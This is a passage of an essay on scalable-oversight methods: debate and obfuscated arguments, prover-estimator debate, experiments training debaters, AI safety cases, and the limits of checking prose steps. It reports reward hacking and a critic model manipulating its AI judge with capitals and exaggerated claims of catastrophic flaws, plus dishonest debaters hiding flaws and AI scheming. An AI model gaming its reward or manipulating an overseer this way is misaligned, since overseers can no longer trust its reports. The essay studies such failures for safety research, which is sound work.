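The judge could instead accept a general objection that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could then raise it against any long honest argument, since small doubts about many steps add up, as they did in the long chains of model answers. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, it is complicated, and almost every step the judge checks turns out to be right. One debater says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it probably contains a mistake.

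The honest debater may have a good reason for doubt but be unable to present it in the debate. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may sense that an approach will go wrong without being able to justify this to a beginner in small steps.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably expose its flaws. That requires either a fairly small argument or one that fails only when many steps are wrong. Suppose an argument with 1,024 leaves fails only if at least 100 of them are false. A judge who checked 22 leaves at random would find a false one about 90 per cent of the time. If one false leaf is enough to make the argument fail, the same number of checks would find it about 2 per cent of the time.

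They expect iterated amplification to have the same limitation. A person can split a question into subquestions that look sensible but that the model can't answer reliably, and the resulting tree of subquestions may look just like a good one.

### Who has to close the gap

Another of Barnes and Christiano's examples translates easily into Lean. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge to anyone who could factor it. A standard test shows quickly that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can choose a number X and argue as follows:

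1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, other than possibly itself.

At least one of these claims is false. Anyone who could always identify the false one could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, so the honest debater can't be expected to know which it is. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They use it only to illustrate the problem.

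The dishonest debater could get Lean to accept this split by writing `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. But in a sound system a false statement has no proof, so at least one `sorry` can never be replaced with a proof, and the recipient can reject the theorem without knowing which lemma is false, or even that RSA-2048 isn't prime. In the logic example, someone could prove 1,023 of the 1,024 leaves and still have no proof of F.

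In a debate, a step stands unless an opponent can show what is wrong with it, whereas in a formal proof the person making the claim must prove each step before it is accepted. Obfuscation works by making the flaw too hard for the opponent to find, but the recipient of a formal proof doesn't need to look for one.

This protection also excludes many true claims, including those that experts have good reason to believe but can't support with a proof Lean can check. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step.

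### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) moves some of this burden to the claimant while keeping debates short. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoided obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

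In the new game, Alice is the prover, who splits claims, and Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's estimate agrees with her.
2. Alice states whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
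3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether it makes the current claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it becomes his current estimate, and the game returns to step 2.
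6. At the bottom of the tree, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains in steps 4 and 6, Bob loses. If k is the number of levels left, the amount is:

```text
(1/ρ)^k  ×  direction  ×  (result − Bob's estimate)
```

The direction is 1 if Alice called the estimate too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for true and 0 for false. The constant ρ, explained below, is greater than 1, so the stakes rise towards the bottom, where a person decides.

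Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives the original claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Every random draw makes the original claim false, as Bob said, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

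Alice can now only pick a subclaim and say that 90 per cent is too low. If a person then judges it, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero. Bob's general doubt, which was useless in the original game, now wins because he no longer has to find the false step and Alice has to find a wrong probability.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are stable in the sense explained below, honesty earns her an average of at least (1/ρ)^(d+1) in a tree with d levels, however capable Bob is. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to about (1/ρ)^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob's reply needs somewhat more computation than Alice's strategy, but less than he would need to solve every subclaim. A dishonest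 Alice therefore earns less than an honest one, even if her arguments are obfuscated.

These guarantees concern average rewards in training, so they don't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in each debate. The theorem also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it from the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Nobody can run that procedure, so training would have to find a similar strategy another way. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but over a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few subclaims.

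The theorem's history shows how easily an error in prose can survive. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who then joined the paper found and fixed the error. The revised version, dated July 2026, thanks Lean for not accepting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Which arguments are stable

Stability measures how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the parent. A split is ρ-stable if, for every probability ε:

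```text
each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε
    ⇒  the parent's answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε
```

The changes may be coordinated to do the most damage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies find that a drug works. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that it does. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to erase the majority. The most damaging arrangement picks 10 of them at random, so each of the 40 changes with probability 1/4 and the majority always disappears, which gives ρ = 4.

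An argument that needs all ten of its steps is much less stable. If exactly one randomly chosen step fails each time, each step changes with probability only 1/10 but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10. Bob can therefore cheat against an honest Alice by calling a true conclusion false and giving each of its ten true steps a 90 per cent chance of being true, as he did with the obfuscated argument. Alice knows that he is wrong, but she can challenge only one small error. The two situations are indistinguishable within the game, so it rejects both arguments.

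A larger ρ also makes training slower. In a tree with five levels, the honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, which is about 1,000 if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

They expect ρ to be low where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science and some legal arguments. A conviction supported by five independent witnesses might have a low ρ, but an alibi that depends on one witness would not. They also suggest that ρ would be low for software with enough overlapping tests that no single test matters much. In the transit comparison, a cost estimate based on twenty similar tunnels would be more stable than a safety argument that fails if one valve sticks.

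Mathematical proofs are likely to be unstable, because one false lemma can ruin the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This division is sensible, but many arguments people care about, such as the physics derivations in the 2020 debates, are neither formal nor especially robust. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true claim, but sometimes there may not be one.

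Even a stable argument needs good probabilities. If each of the 40 favourable studies has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 10 are wrong is below one in 10,000. If they all use the same dataset, and it has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, the chance of losing the majority is 5 per cent. Bob can express such a link between subclaims only if he knows about it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that existing methods, including debate, don't combine correlated evidence satisfactorily.

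### Experiments with trained debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models to play the prover-estimator game, in what they describe as its first complete test. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and stronger models stood in for the human judge.

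The prover and estimator learned almost nothing. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with a larger model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50 per cent.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and argue that model size alone doesn't explain the failure. But models that can't write relevant subclaims aren't a fair test of the theory, and Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute it.

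A simpler form of debate has done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, studies reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reward hacking* is when a model learns to get a high reward without doing the task well. One model solved a competition mathematics problem, another criticized the solution, and a third judged whether it was correct. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while the solver's real accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers.

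The critic also tried to manipulate the judge with bold type, capital letters and claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its visible criticism, this worked so well that accuracy collapsed. One of the paper's debate prompts limits the criticism to 150 words, which might also rule out a careful explanation of a subtle mistake.

The judge's ability matters too. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate helped only when the judge's ability was above a certain level.

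None of these results shows whether trained models can overcome obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou used shallow trees without deliberately hidden flaws, and the DeepMind debaters criticized whole solutions without splitting them recursively. Guan and Hou recommend getting the game to work on simple claims before testing it on deep trees with hidden flaws.

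## Safety cases written as trees of claims

Engineers were writing arguments as trees of claims long before AI researchers were. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and others now use them too, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their AI safety frameworks.

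Engineers need an argument because testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough. A commercial aircraft should have a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will last as long again is only about 50 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that reaching the aircraft standard by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators certify aircraft much sooner because engineers have good reasons, before testing starts, to expect few or no critical faults, and a safety case sets out those reasons.

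### Claims, side-claims and evidence

At the top of a safety case is a claim about the whole system. Argument steps support each claim with subclaims, and the branches end in evidence, such as test results and reviews, or in stated assumptions. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Suppose engineers claim that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries because one crossed it safely. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds of defeater, which for the bridge might be:

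- rebutting: another 40-tonne lorry bent a girder yesterday, so the claim is false;
- undermining: the scales that weighed the lorry were faulty, so the evidence is poor;
- undercutting: the lorry did weigh 40 tonnes, but one crossing shows little about thousands.

In Ought's film-review experiment, the second expert could not explain an undercutting defeater. Engineers can raise any kind of defeater, but they have no structured way to search for them, as Gohar and Hunter (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. The paper's seven categories of defeater are a first attempt to provide one.

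Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is stricter than most. It requires every step inside the tree to be deductive, so that the parent must be true if everything below it is. To achieve this, a step usually needs a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the subclaims suffice:

```text
side-claim  and  subclaim 1  and  subclaim 2  and ...   ⇒   parent claim
```

Logically, a side-claim is another subclaim, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate so that reviewers will examine it. If a step divides a safety claim by hazard, for example, the side-claim must state that engineers have found every hazard and considered them both singly and in combination. The earlier review of servers and routers would have needed a side-claim about attacks that combine the two.

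Uncertain judgement then enters mainly with the evidence, in two stages. A measured claim states what the evidence is, and a useful claim states what it means for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the sample left out planes that had crashed, these measurements showed where a plane could be hit and still get home. Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where the returning planes had fewer holes, such as the engines, although the measurements had seemed to support armouring the fuselage.

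Some doubts will remain, and whoever writes the case must list them and show that the risk is negligible. They must also count the doubts, because ten minor ones may be acceptable when a hundred are not.

A program can check the shape of the tree, for instance that every branch ends in evidence or an assumption. But Bloomfield and Rushby's software doesn't interpret the sentences, and it treats every step as sound until a person attaches a defeater. Lean, by contrast, rejects a step until it has a proof. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes an attempt to analyse the meaning of claims with a logic-programming engine, but people still have to judge whether each step is sound.

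### Seven days to take an AI system offline

Barrett and colleagues applied this method to a published template for an AI safety case. One of the template's claims is that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticize the template for supporting this claim directly with evidence, without an argument to connect them. Barrett and colleagues wrote a hypothetical argument to fill the gap, and made clear that they didn't consider it a strong one. Part of it, slightly reworded, is:

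```text
Claim:       the developer detects a new type of attack and takes
             the AI offline within 7 days

Subclaim 1:  monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day
Subclaim 2:  staff update the safety case within 5 days of detection
Subclaim 3:  staff take the AI offline within 1 day of the safety
             case's top claim becoming false
```

The numbers add up to seven days, but the AI could stay online for nine if two days pass before a manager reads the updated safety case. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay.

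The wording of subclaim 3 obscures another condition. The top claim might become false when attackers discover a new method, days before anyone at the company knows. Staff can act only once they realize the claim is false, so the argument holds only if updating the safety case makes them realize it.

The evidence for subclaim 3 is a successful test of the emergency shutdown procedure. This evidence depends on the side-claim that the test represents real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater to that side-claim, which is that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure.

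Another branch supports the claim that a week is fast enough with evidence that no past attack of a new type caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. Applying this evidence to an attack using AI assumes that AI doesn't make such attacks more damaging. The two periods also differ, since the AI's seven days include up to a day before detection and the historical seven days start after it. The developer must also assume that taking the AI offline stops the damage, which it might not if malicious software is already spreading. Barrett and colleagues note that the argument ignores harms other than financial losses.

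None of these conditions requires difficult logic. Anyone could find them by asking how all the subclaims could be true and the parent claim still false. The method makes this question hard to avoid, but it can't guarantee that people will think of every answer.

The estimated confidence in the three subclaims was 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) multiply these in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* to get 22 per cent for the parent, before accounting for any doubt about the side-claim. Multiplying is correct here because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Barrett and colleagues found that a slightly larger part of the case, with seven components, needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend such calculations for every kind of step, because two subclaims can also support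 the same conclusion in different ways and make it more certain.

### Deductive steps and uncertain premises

Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning their evidence makes the conclusion likely but doesn't guarantee it. Rushby (2017) himself said that a safety case can't be expected to prove its claim, because the world is uncertain and engineers' knowledge of it is incomplete. Writing such an argument as a series of deductions could make it look more certain than it is. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon thinks it unclear whether putting safety arguments into formal logic improves them enough to justify the cost, although computer scientists tend to associate formality with rigour. Fewer people may also be able to review a formalized argument.

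Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a deductive step doesn't make its premises certain, so the conclusion is still only as plausible as its premises. If a step is inductive, meaning that the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, then either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), permits inductive steps only where they are absolutely necessary. Their *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) tells engineers to flag these steps and treat them with special care.

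This is a good reason to write down the missing condition, but it makes the deductive form a weak safeguard. An author can make any step deductive by adding the side-claim "if these subclaims are true, so is the parent". The step is then valid but brings nobody closer to knowing whether the parent is true, as when "12 divides m" is split into "1 divides m" and "12 divides m". A side-claim helps only if it is specific enough to investigate, like the one about delays.

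People can also fill in every part of a safety case without thinking about the system. Feakins and colleagues describe the danger of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used only to rubber-stamp a decision. They argue that AI safety cases rely too much on tests of the finished system. Aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and test flights without crashes are only part of the argument for their safety.

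### Judgement inside the subtasks

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine a plan for safety assessments, which AI agents increasingly help to produce. Under this plan, each generation of agents gathers evidence about whether the next one is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. People or agents then combine the evidence into a probability. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this probability could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

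Nobody can safely test an AI system by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how relevant an experiment on one model is to a different, more capable one. In Assurance 2.0, this judgment is the step from a measured claim to a useful one.

Splitting the assessment into subtasks doesn't remove the need for this judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate and iterated amplification assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about how much an experiment shows. They still think decomposition is useful if people can judge the subtasks more reliably than the whole. It is an open question whether people can do so in this kind of research.

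### Three tests with one assumption

Even if every judgement is right, someone has to combine them. Suppose an AI system has a dangerous fault, and each of three tests misses it 10 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it 0.1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that all three tests assume the system behaves the same way in testing as in real use. This assumption fails 5 per cent of the time, and when it does, every test misses the fault. To keep each test's overall miss rate at 10 per cent, each must miss the fault about 5.3 per cent of the time when the assumption holds. The chance that all three miss it is then:

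```text
0.05  +  0.95 × 0.053³   ≈   0.0501
```

That is about fifty times the figure for independent tests. More tests of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of tests | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss the fault, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so studying each test separately would not reveal the problem. If the system had a 20 per cent chance of being faulty before testing, and the tests never raise false alarms, three clean results lower that chance to about 1 in 4,000 if the tests are independent, but only to about 1 in 80 if they share the assumption. Adding one test that has the same 10 per cent miss rate but doesn't depend on the assumption would cut the chance of missing the fault from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a larger reduction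 than any number of additional tests that depend on it would give.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a new agent safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Papers can also share errors because the agents that wrote them had the same training, or because their human reviewers have the same biases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a similar weakness. One of the defeaters listed in that case is that two claims depend on the same evaluation method instead of independent evaluations.

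Checking the papers in pairs isn't always enough to show that their errors are independent. Suppose three papers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and any two are both wrong 1 per cent of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. It is still possible that whenever two are wrong, the third is too. All three would then be wrong 1 per cent of the time, ten times as often as if all their errors were independent.

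Bowkis and colleagues consider debate and similar methods unsuitable for safety assessments because of such links. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so combining the parts is simple. But in a safety assessment, each subtask produces a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another in complicated ways.

Bloomfield and Rushby handle the simplest cases by making independence a side-claim. In one example, testing gives engineers 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives them 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, which leaves 99.5 per cent confidence. But if the engineers are only 90 per cent confident that the methods are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 by 90 per cent and get 89.5 per cent, which is less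 than testing alone gave. This is too pessimistic, because testing would still support 95 per cent confidence even if the analysis added nothing. Allowing for that gives about 99 per cent.

For more complicated links, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts depend on which others, with probabilities attached. Suppose engineers use one specification to write both a program and the answer key for its tests. In Bloomfield and Rushby's invented figures, the answer key is wrong 5 per cent of the time if the specification is right and 98 per cent if the specification is wrong. A program with the same mistake as the answer key could then pass. The safety case's tree doesn't record such dependencies, so software can't derive the network from it, and a person has to notice that the program and the answer key have a common source.

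Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of evidence instead. An agent could pick the few most important papers, but then everyone has to trust its choice. Or it could produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. These would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could check these few studies more carefully, but if the original papers shared a false assumption, studies that reproduced the same mistake would score well.

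## Why a formal step can be checked alone and a step in prose often cannot

Someone who reviews only one of those studies can't see that the others share its false assumption. But once Lean has checked the proof that 3 divides n²(n² − 1), no mistake elsewhere can make that lemma false. Several properties of formal proof explain this, and ordinary reasoning often lacks them.

### New facts can undo an ordinary inference

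Logicians call a form of inference monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. If Γ and Δ are any lists of premises:

```text
if   Γ ⊢ p   then   Γ, Δ ⊢ p
```

A checker can verify a formal step without considering what else is known, because adding premises cannot make a valid step invalid. For example, the lemma that 3 divides n²(n² − 1) follows from the premise that n is an integer. It still follows if someone adds that n is odd or states an unrelated fact. It follows even if someone adds that 3 does not divide n²(n² − 1). The premises then contradict each other, which makes the step useless but still valid, because anything follows from a contradiction.

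Most reasoning outside mathematics is defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". The premises support the conclusion, but further information can defeat it. In 1949, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that judges reason this way. An agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still not be one because of a special circumstance, such as one side having signed under threat.

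The philosopher John Pollock, who developed one of the main theories of such reasoning, gives an example in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some are not. The observer should give up the conclusion but can keep every premise, since the swans they saw were still white. In a deductive argument, nobody can consistently reject the conclusion without also rejecting a premise. Next, a reliable friend says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's remark no longer counts, so the original conclusion is reasonable again.

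The inference from the observed swans to all swans stayed the same, but whether to accept it changed twice. A judge who sees only the observations can estimate how strongly they support the conclusion, but can't tell whether something else defeats it. Ought's judges had the same problem with the quote about activists, which meant something different in the full review.

### A lemma that changes the answer

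The encyclopedia treats reasoning by lemmas as a minimum requirement for any logic. If a statement already follows from some premises, adding it to them should not change what else follows. Deductive logic meets this requirement, but some formal systems for defeasible reasoning don't. One is default logic, which the computer scientist Ray Reiter published in 1980. Its rules allow a conclusion as long as it doesn't contradict anything else one knows or has concluded.

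Suppose a delivery company uses two such rules:

- Assume that a parcel went by train.
- If a parcel went by train or by lorry, assume that it went by lorry and not by train.

With no other information, only the first rule can apply, so the parcel went by train. It follows that the parcel went by train or by lorry. The second rule still can't apply, because its conclusion would contradict the first. Suppose someone records "it went by train or by lorry" as an established fact and passes it to a colleague without saying where it came from. The colleague can start with the second rule and conclude that the parcel went by lorry. Both people followed the rules, but reusing a correct intermediate result changed the conclusion.

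Default logic is a formal system with exact rules, but a checker still has to compare each step with every other conclusion before accepting it. Exact rules alone therefore don't make a step safe to check in isolation. Lean's kernel can skip this comparison because its logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

A formal judgement lists everything its conclusion may rely on. In prose, people leave out most of what they rely on, often without noticing. Pollock imagines someone standing between two clock towers who reads 2:45 on one clock, turns round, reads 2:45 on the other and reports that the clocks agree. That conclusion depends on the premise that the first clock didn't jump to another time during the turn, which hardly anyone would write down.

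A step in prose is easier to check when its reasons are written out in full. "Herbert says so" is short for three premises: Herbert says so, he is an ornithologist, and ornithologists are reliable about birds. But for claims about the world, the list of premises may have no end. The encyclopedia points out that rules about nature often have exceptions that nobody has met yet and perhaps nobody can imagine. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a similar difficulty in the 1960s when they tried to program computers to reason about actions. A boat will get its passengers across a river if it floats and has oars, unless it leaks, someone has chained it to the bank, the river has frozen, and so on.

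People deal with this by treating some descriptions as complete. Readers of a puzzle about crossing a river assume there is no bridge, because the puzzle doesn't mention one. Travellers who see no three o'clock flight in a timetable conclude that there isn't one. These conclusions are reasonable because puzzles and timetables normally list whatever matters. A paragraph from a medical paper follows no such convention, so when Elicit's language model found no mention of a placebo in the paragraph it received, this revealed little about whether the trial used one.

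A reader also can't tell from a prose step alone whether evidence is missing. Three quotes from a review look the same whether or not a fourth would reverse their meaning. In Lean, a missing premise usually causes a noticeable problem. For example, when Hilbert's planner left a necessary premise out of a lemma, the prover got stuck.

### One word with two meanings

Suppose that in the transit comparison, one person reports that the first design will cost £2 billion, counting tunnels and stations, and another reports that the second will cost £2.5 billion, counting trains as well. Both answered the question "what will it cost?" correctly, but an official who compares the two figures may choose the more expensive design. The mistake is in comparing them, so checking each answer separately won't reveal it.

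In Lean, a defined term has the same definition wherever a proof uses it, so its meaning can't change between a lemma and the theorem that relies on it. The two kinds of cost would be two different terms, and Lean would reject a proof that substituted one for the other without showing that they were equal. The definition may still not be what a reader expects. For example, 2 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

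In prose, meaning can shift even within one step, as when "the film" became "the film's political statement" in Ought's tree about the film banned in China.

### Strong links in a broken chain

If p entails q and q entails r, then p entails r, and the same is true of a chain with a million links. Evidential support can fail to carry through even a short chain. Suppose a reserve has 1,000 birds, of which 950 can fly, and ten of the flightless ones are penguins. Being a penguin guarantees that an animal is a bird, and being a bird on this reserve is strong evidence that it can fly, yet none of the penguins can.

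| Inference | Correct in |
|---|---|
| It is a penguin, so it is a bird | 10 of 10 cases |
| It is a bird, so it flies | 950 of 1,000 cases |
| It is a penguin, so it flies | 0 of 10 cases |

The first step, from penguin to bird, is certain, and the second, from bird to flying, is 95 per cent reliable, but together they lead to a conclusion that is always false. This differs from small errors adding up over a long chain, since there are only two steps and one is certain. A judge who sees only "it is a bird, so it flies" should answer 95 per cent. Penguins are among the exceptions, but only someone who has seen the first step knows that the bird is a penguin.

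The 95 per cent figure does guarantee something about large groups. Only 50 birds in the reserve can't fly, so at least 90 per cent of any 500 birds can, and at least half of any 100. For a group of 50 or fewer, the figure guarantees nothing. Arguments usually move from a specific case to a broad category, so they often start from a small group.

The chain also fails if "supports" means only "makes more likely". Suppose the reserve also has 9,000 mammals, none of which can fly. Learning that an animal is a penguin raises the chance that it is a bird from 10 per cent to 100. Learning that an animal is a bird raises the chance that it flies from 9.5 per cent to 95. But learning that an animal is a penguin lowers the chance that it flies from 9.5 per cent to zero. Support of this kind doesn't automatically pass along a chain, as Roche explains in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic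 support*, but the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji found a condition under which it does.

In this example, Shogenji's condition would require that once we know whether an animal is a bird, learning that it is a penguin does not change the chance that it flies. Roche showed that a weaker condition is enough, under which the extra information may raise that chance but not lower it. Here it lowers the chance from 95 per cent to zero, so both conditions fail. Someone has to look at the two steps together to test either condition.

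Lean would not accept "every bird flies" as a lemma, because 50 birds are counterexamples. Someone could prove that every bird outside a list of exceptions flies, but to apply this to a penguin, they would have to prove that it isn't on the list, and they would fail. The same difficulty arose earlier with the claim that 8 divides n²(n² − 1) for odd n. Many theories of defeasible reasoning let a more specific rule, such as "penguins don't fly", override a general one. This works only if the person applying the general rule knows about the specific one.

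### Sound pieces that can't be combined

Two formal lemmas proved from the same premises can always be used together, but defeasible conclusions can contradict each other even when each has excellent support. Pollock discusses a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9999 per cent chance of losing, which seems a very good reason to conclude that it will lose. But drawing this conclusion about every ticket implies that no ticket will win, which contradicts the premise that one will.

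Pollock answers that the arguments about the tickets defeat one another, so one should conclude only that each ticket is very likely to lose. A person has to know about the other tickets to see that the arguments defeat one another. The honest debater facing an obfuscated argument had a similar problem, with one false leaf among 1,024.

Splitting a question into cases, such as even and odd n, is always safe in a deductive proof but can mislead with statistical evidence. In a well-known comparison of 700 kidney-stone operations, surgeons used either open surgery or a keyhole method, with these success rates:

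| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole method |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 93% | 87% |
| 2 cm or larger | 73% | 69% |
| All | 78% | 83% |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the keyhole method on both small and large stones, but a lower one overall, because surgeons had used the keyhole method mostly on small stones, which are easier to remove. If one person studied the small stones and another studied the large ones, both would correctly report that open surgery did better, but someone combining their reports couldn't conclude that it did better overall. The separate results for each stone size may well be the better guide for choosing a treatment, but only someone who knows how surgeons chose their patients can tell.

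### How different are proofs in prose?

Mathematicians wrote proofs in prose for centuries before proof assistants existed, and most of their theorems have held up. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore think this contrast between formal and informal proof is exaggerated.

In an influential 1979 paper, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result. They thought a formal proof that a program is correct would be so long and tedious that nobody would want to read it, so people could never come to trust it in this way.

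They were right that mathematicians don't judge each step in isolation. Sun's AI agent, for example, rejected valid proofs that relied on specialists' unstated conventions. But their objection to formal proofs is less convincing now, because people can rely on a small kernel to check a proof that nobody has read. The social process is still important for deciding whether the theorem says what its authors intended.

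The philosopher Jody Azzouni argues that an ordinary proof indicates a formal one that nobody needs to write down, which would explain why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct. Yacin Hamami has described how a reader might judge an informal step by breaking it into smaller inferences that mathematical training has made routine. Jeremy Avigad asks how informal proofs can be reliable if a single mistake can ruin a long formal derivation. He points to mathematicians' habits, such as dividing arguments into modules, trying examples and finding several routes to the same result.

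This view fits the proof of Rolle's theorem, where a trained reader can recover the few premises that the last sentence leaves out. A weakness of the view is that a prose proof may correspond to many formal proofs, and someone can be convinced that one of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3 without having any particular one in mind. Still, within mathematics the difference between prose and formal proofs looks mostly like one of degree, because a prose proof can be fully formalized, though doing so may take many times as many lines.

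Someone checking the claim that a film critic admires a film's politics has no clear point at which to stop looking for facts that might defeat it. They would still have to decide when to stop if the claim were written in formal notation with premises from which it follows. A step can be checked alone when its list of relevant premises is complete, whether it is written in words or symbols. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the prompts were in ordinary English, but each move could be judged alone because nothing outside the prompt mattered. Steps in default logic are written in symbols but can't be checked alone, because they depend on everything else someone has concluded.

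Checking a formal step also requires context, because the kernel has to look up definitions and earlier lemmas. But all of this context is in files the kernel can read, so no one has to guess what else might be relevant.

### Choosing the pieces

Being able to check each step alone makes a split easier to verify, but not easier to find. In both formal and informal work, choosing the pieces requires an overview of the whole problem. Tao's volunteers could work without that overview, but Tao needed it, as does Hilbert's planner.

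Strict factored cognition is more demanding than either of these projects because the people who divide the questions also have little time and see little context, except perhaps at the top of the tree. The success of formal proof therefore doesn't show that factored cognition can work, even in mathematics.

### Wentworth's case against factored cognition

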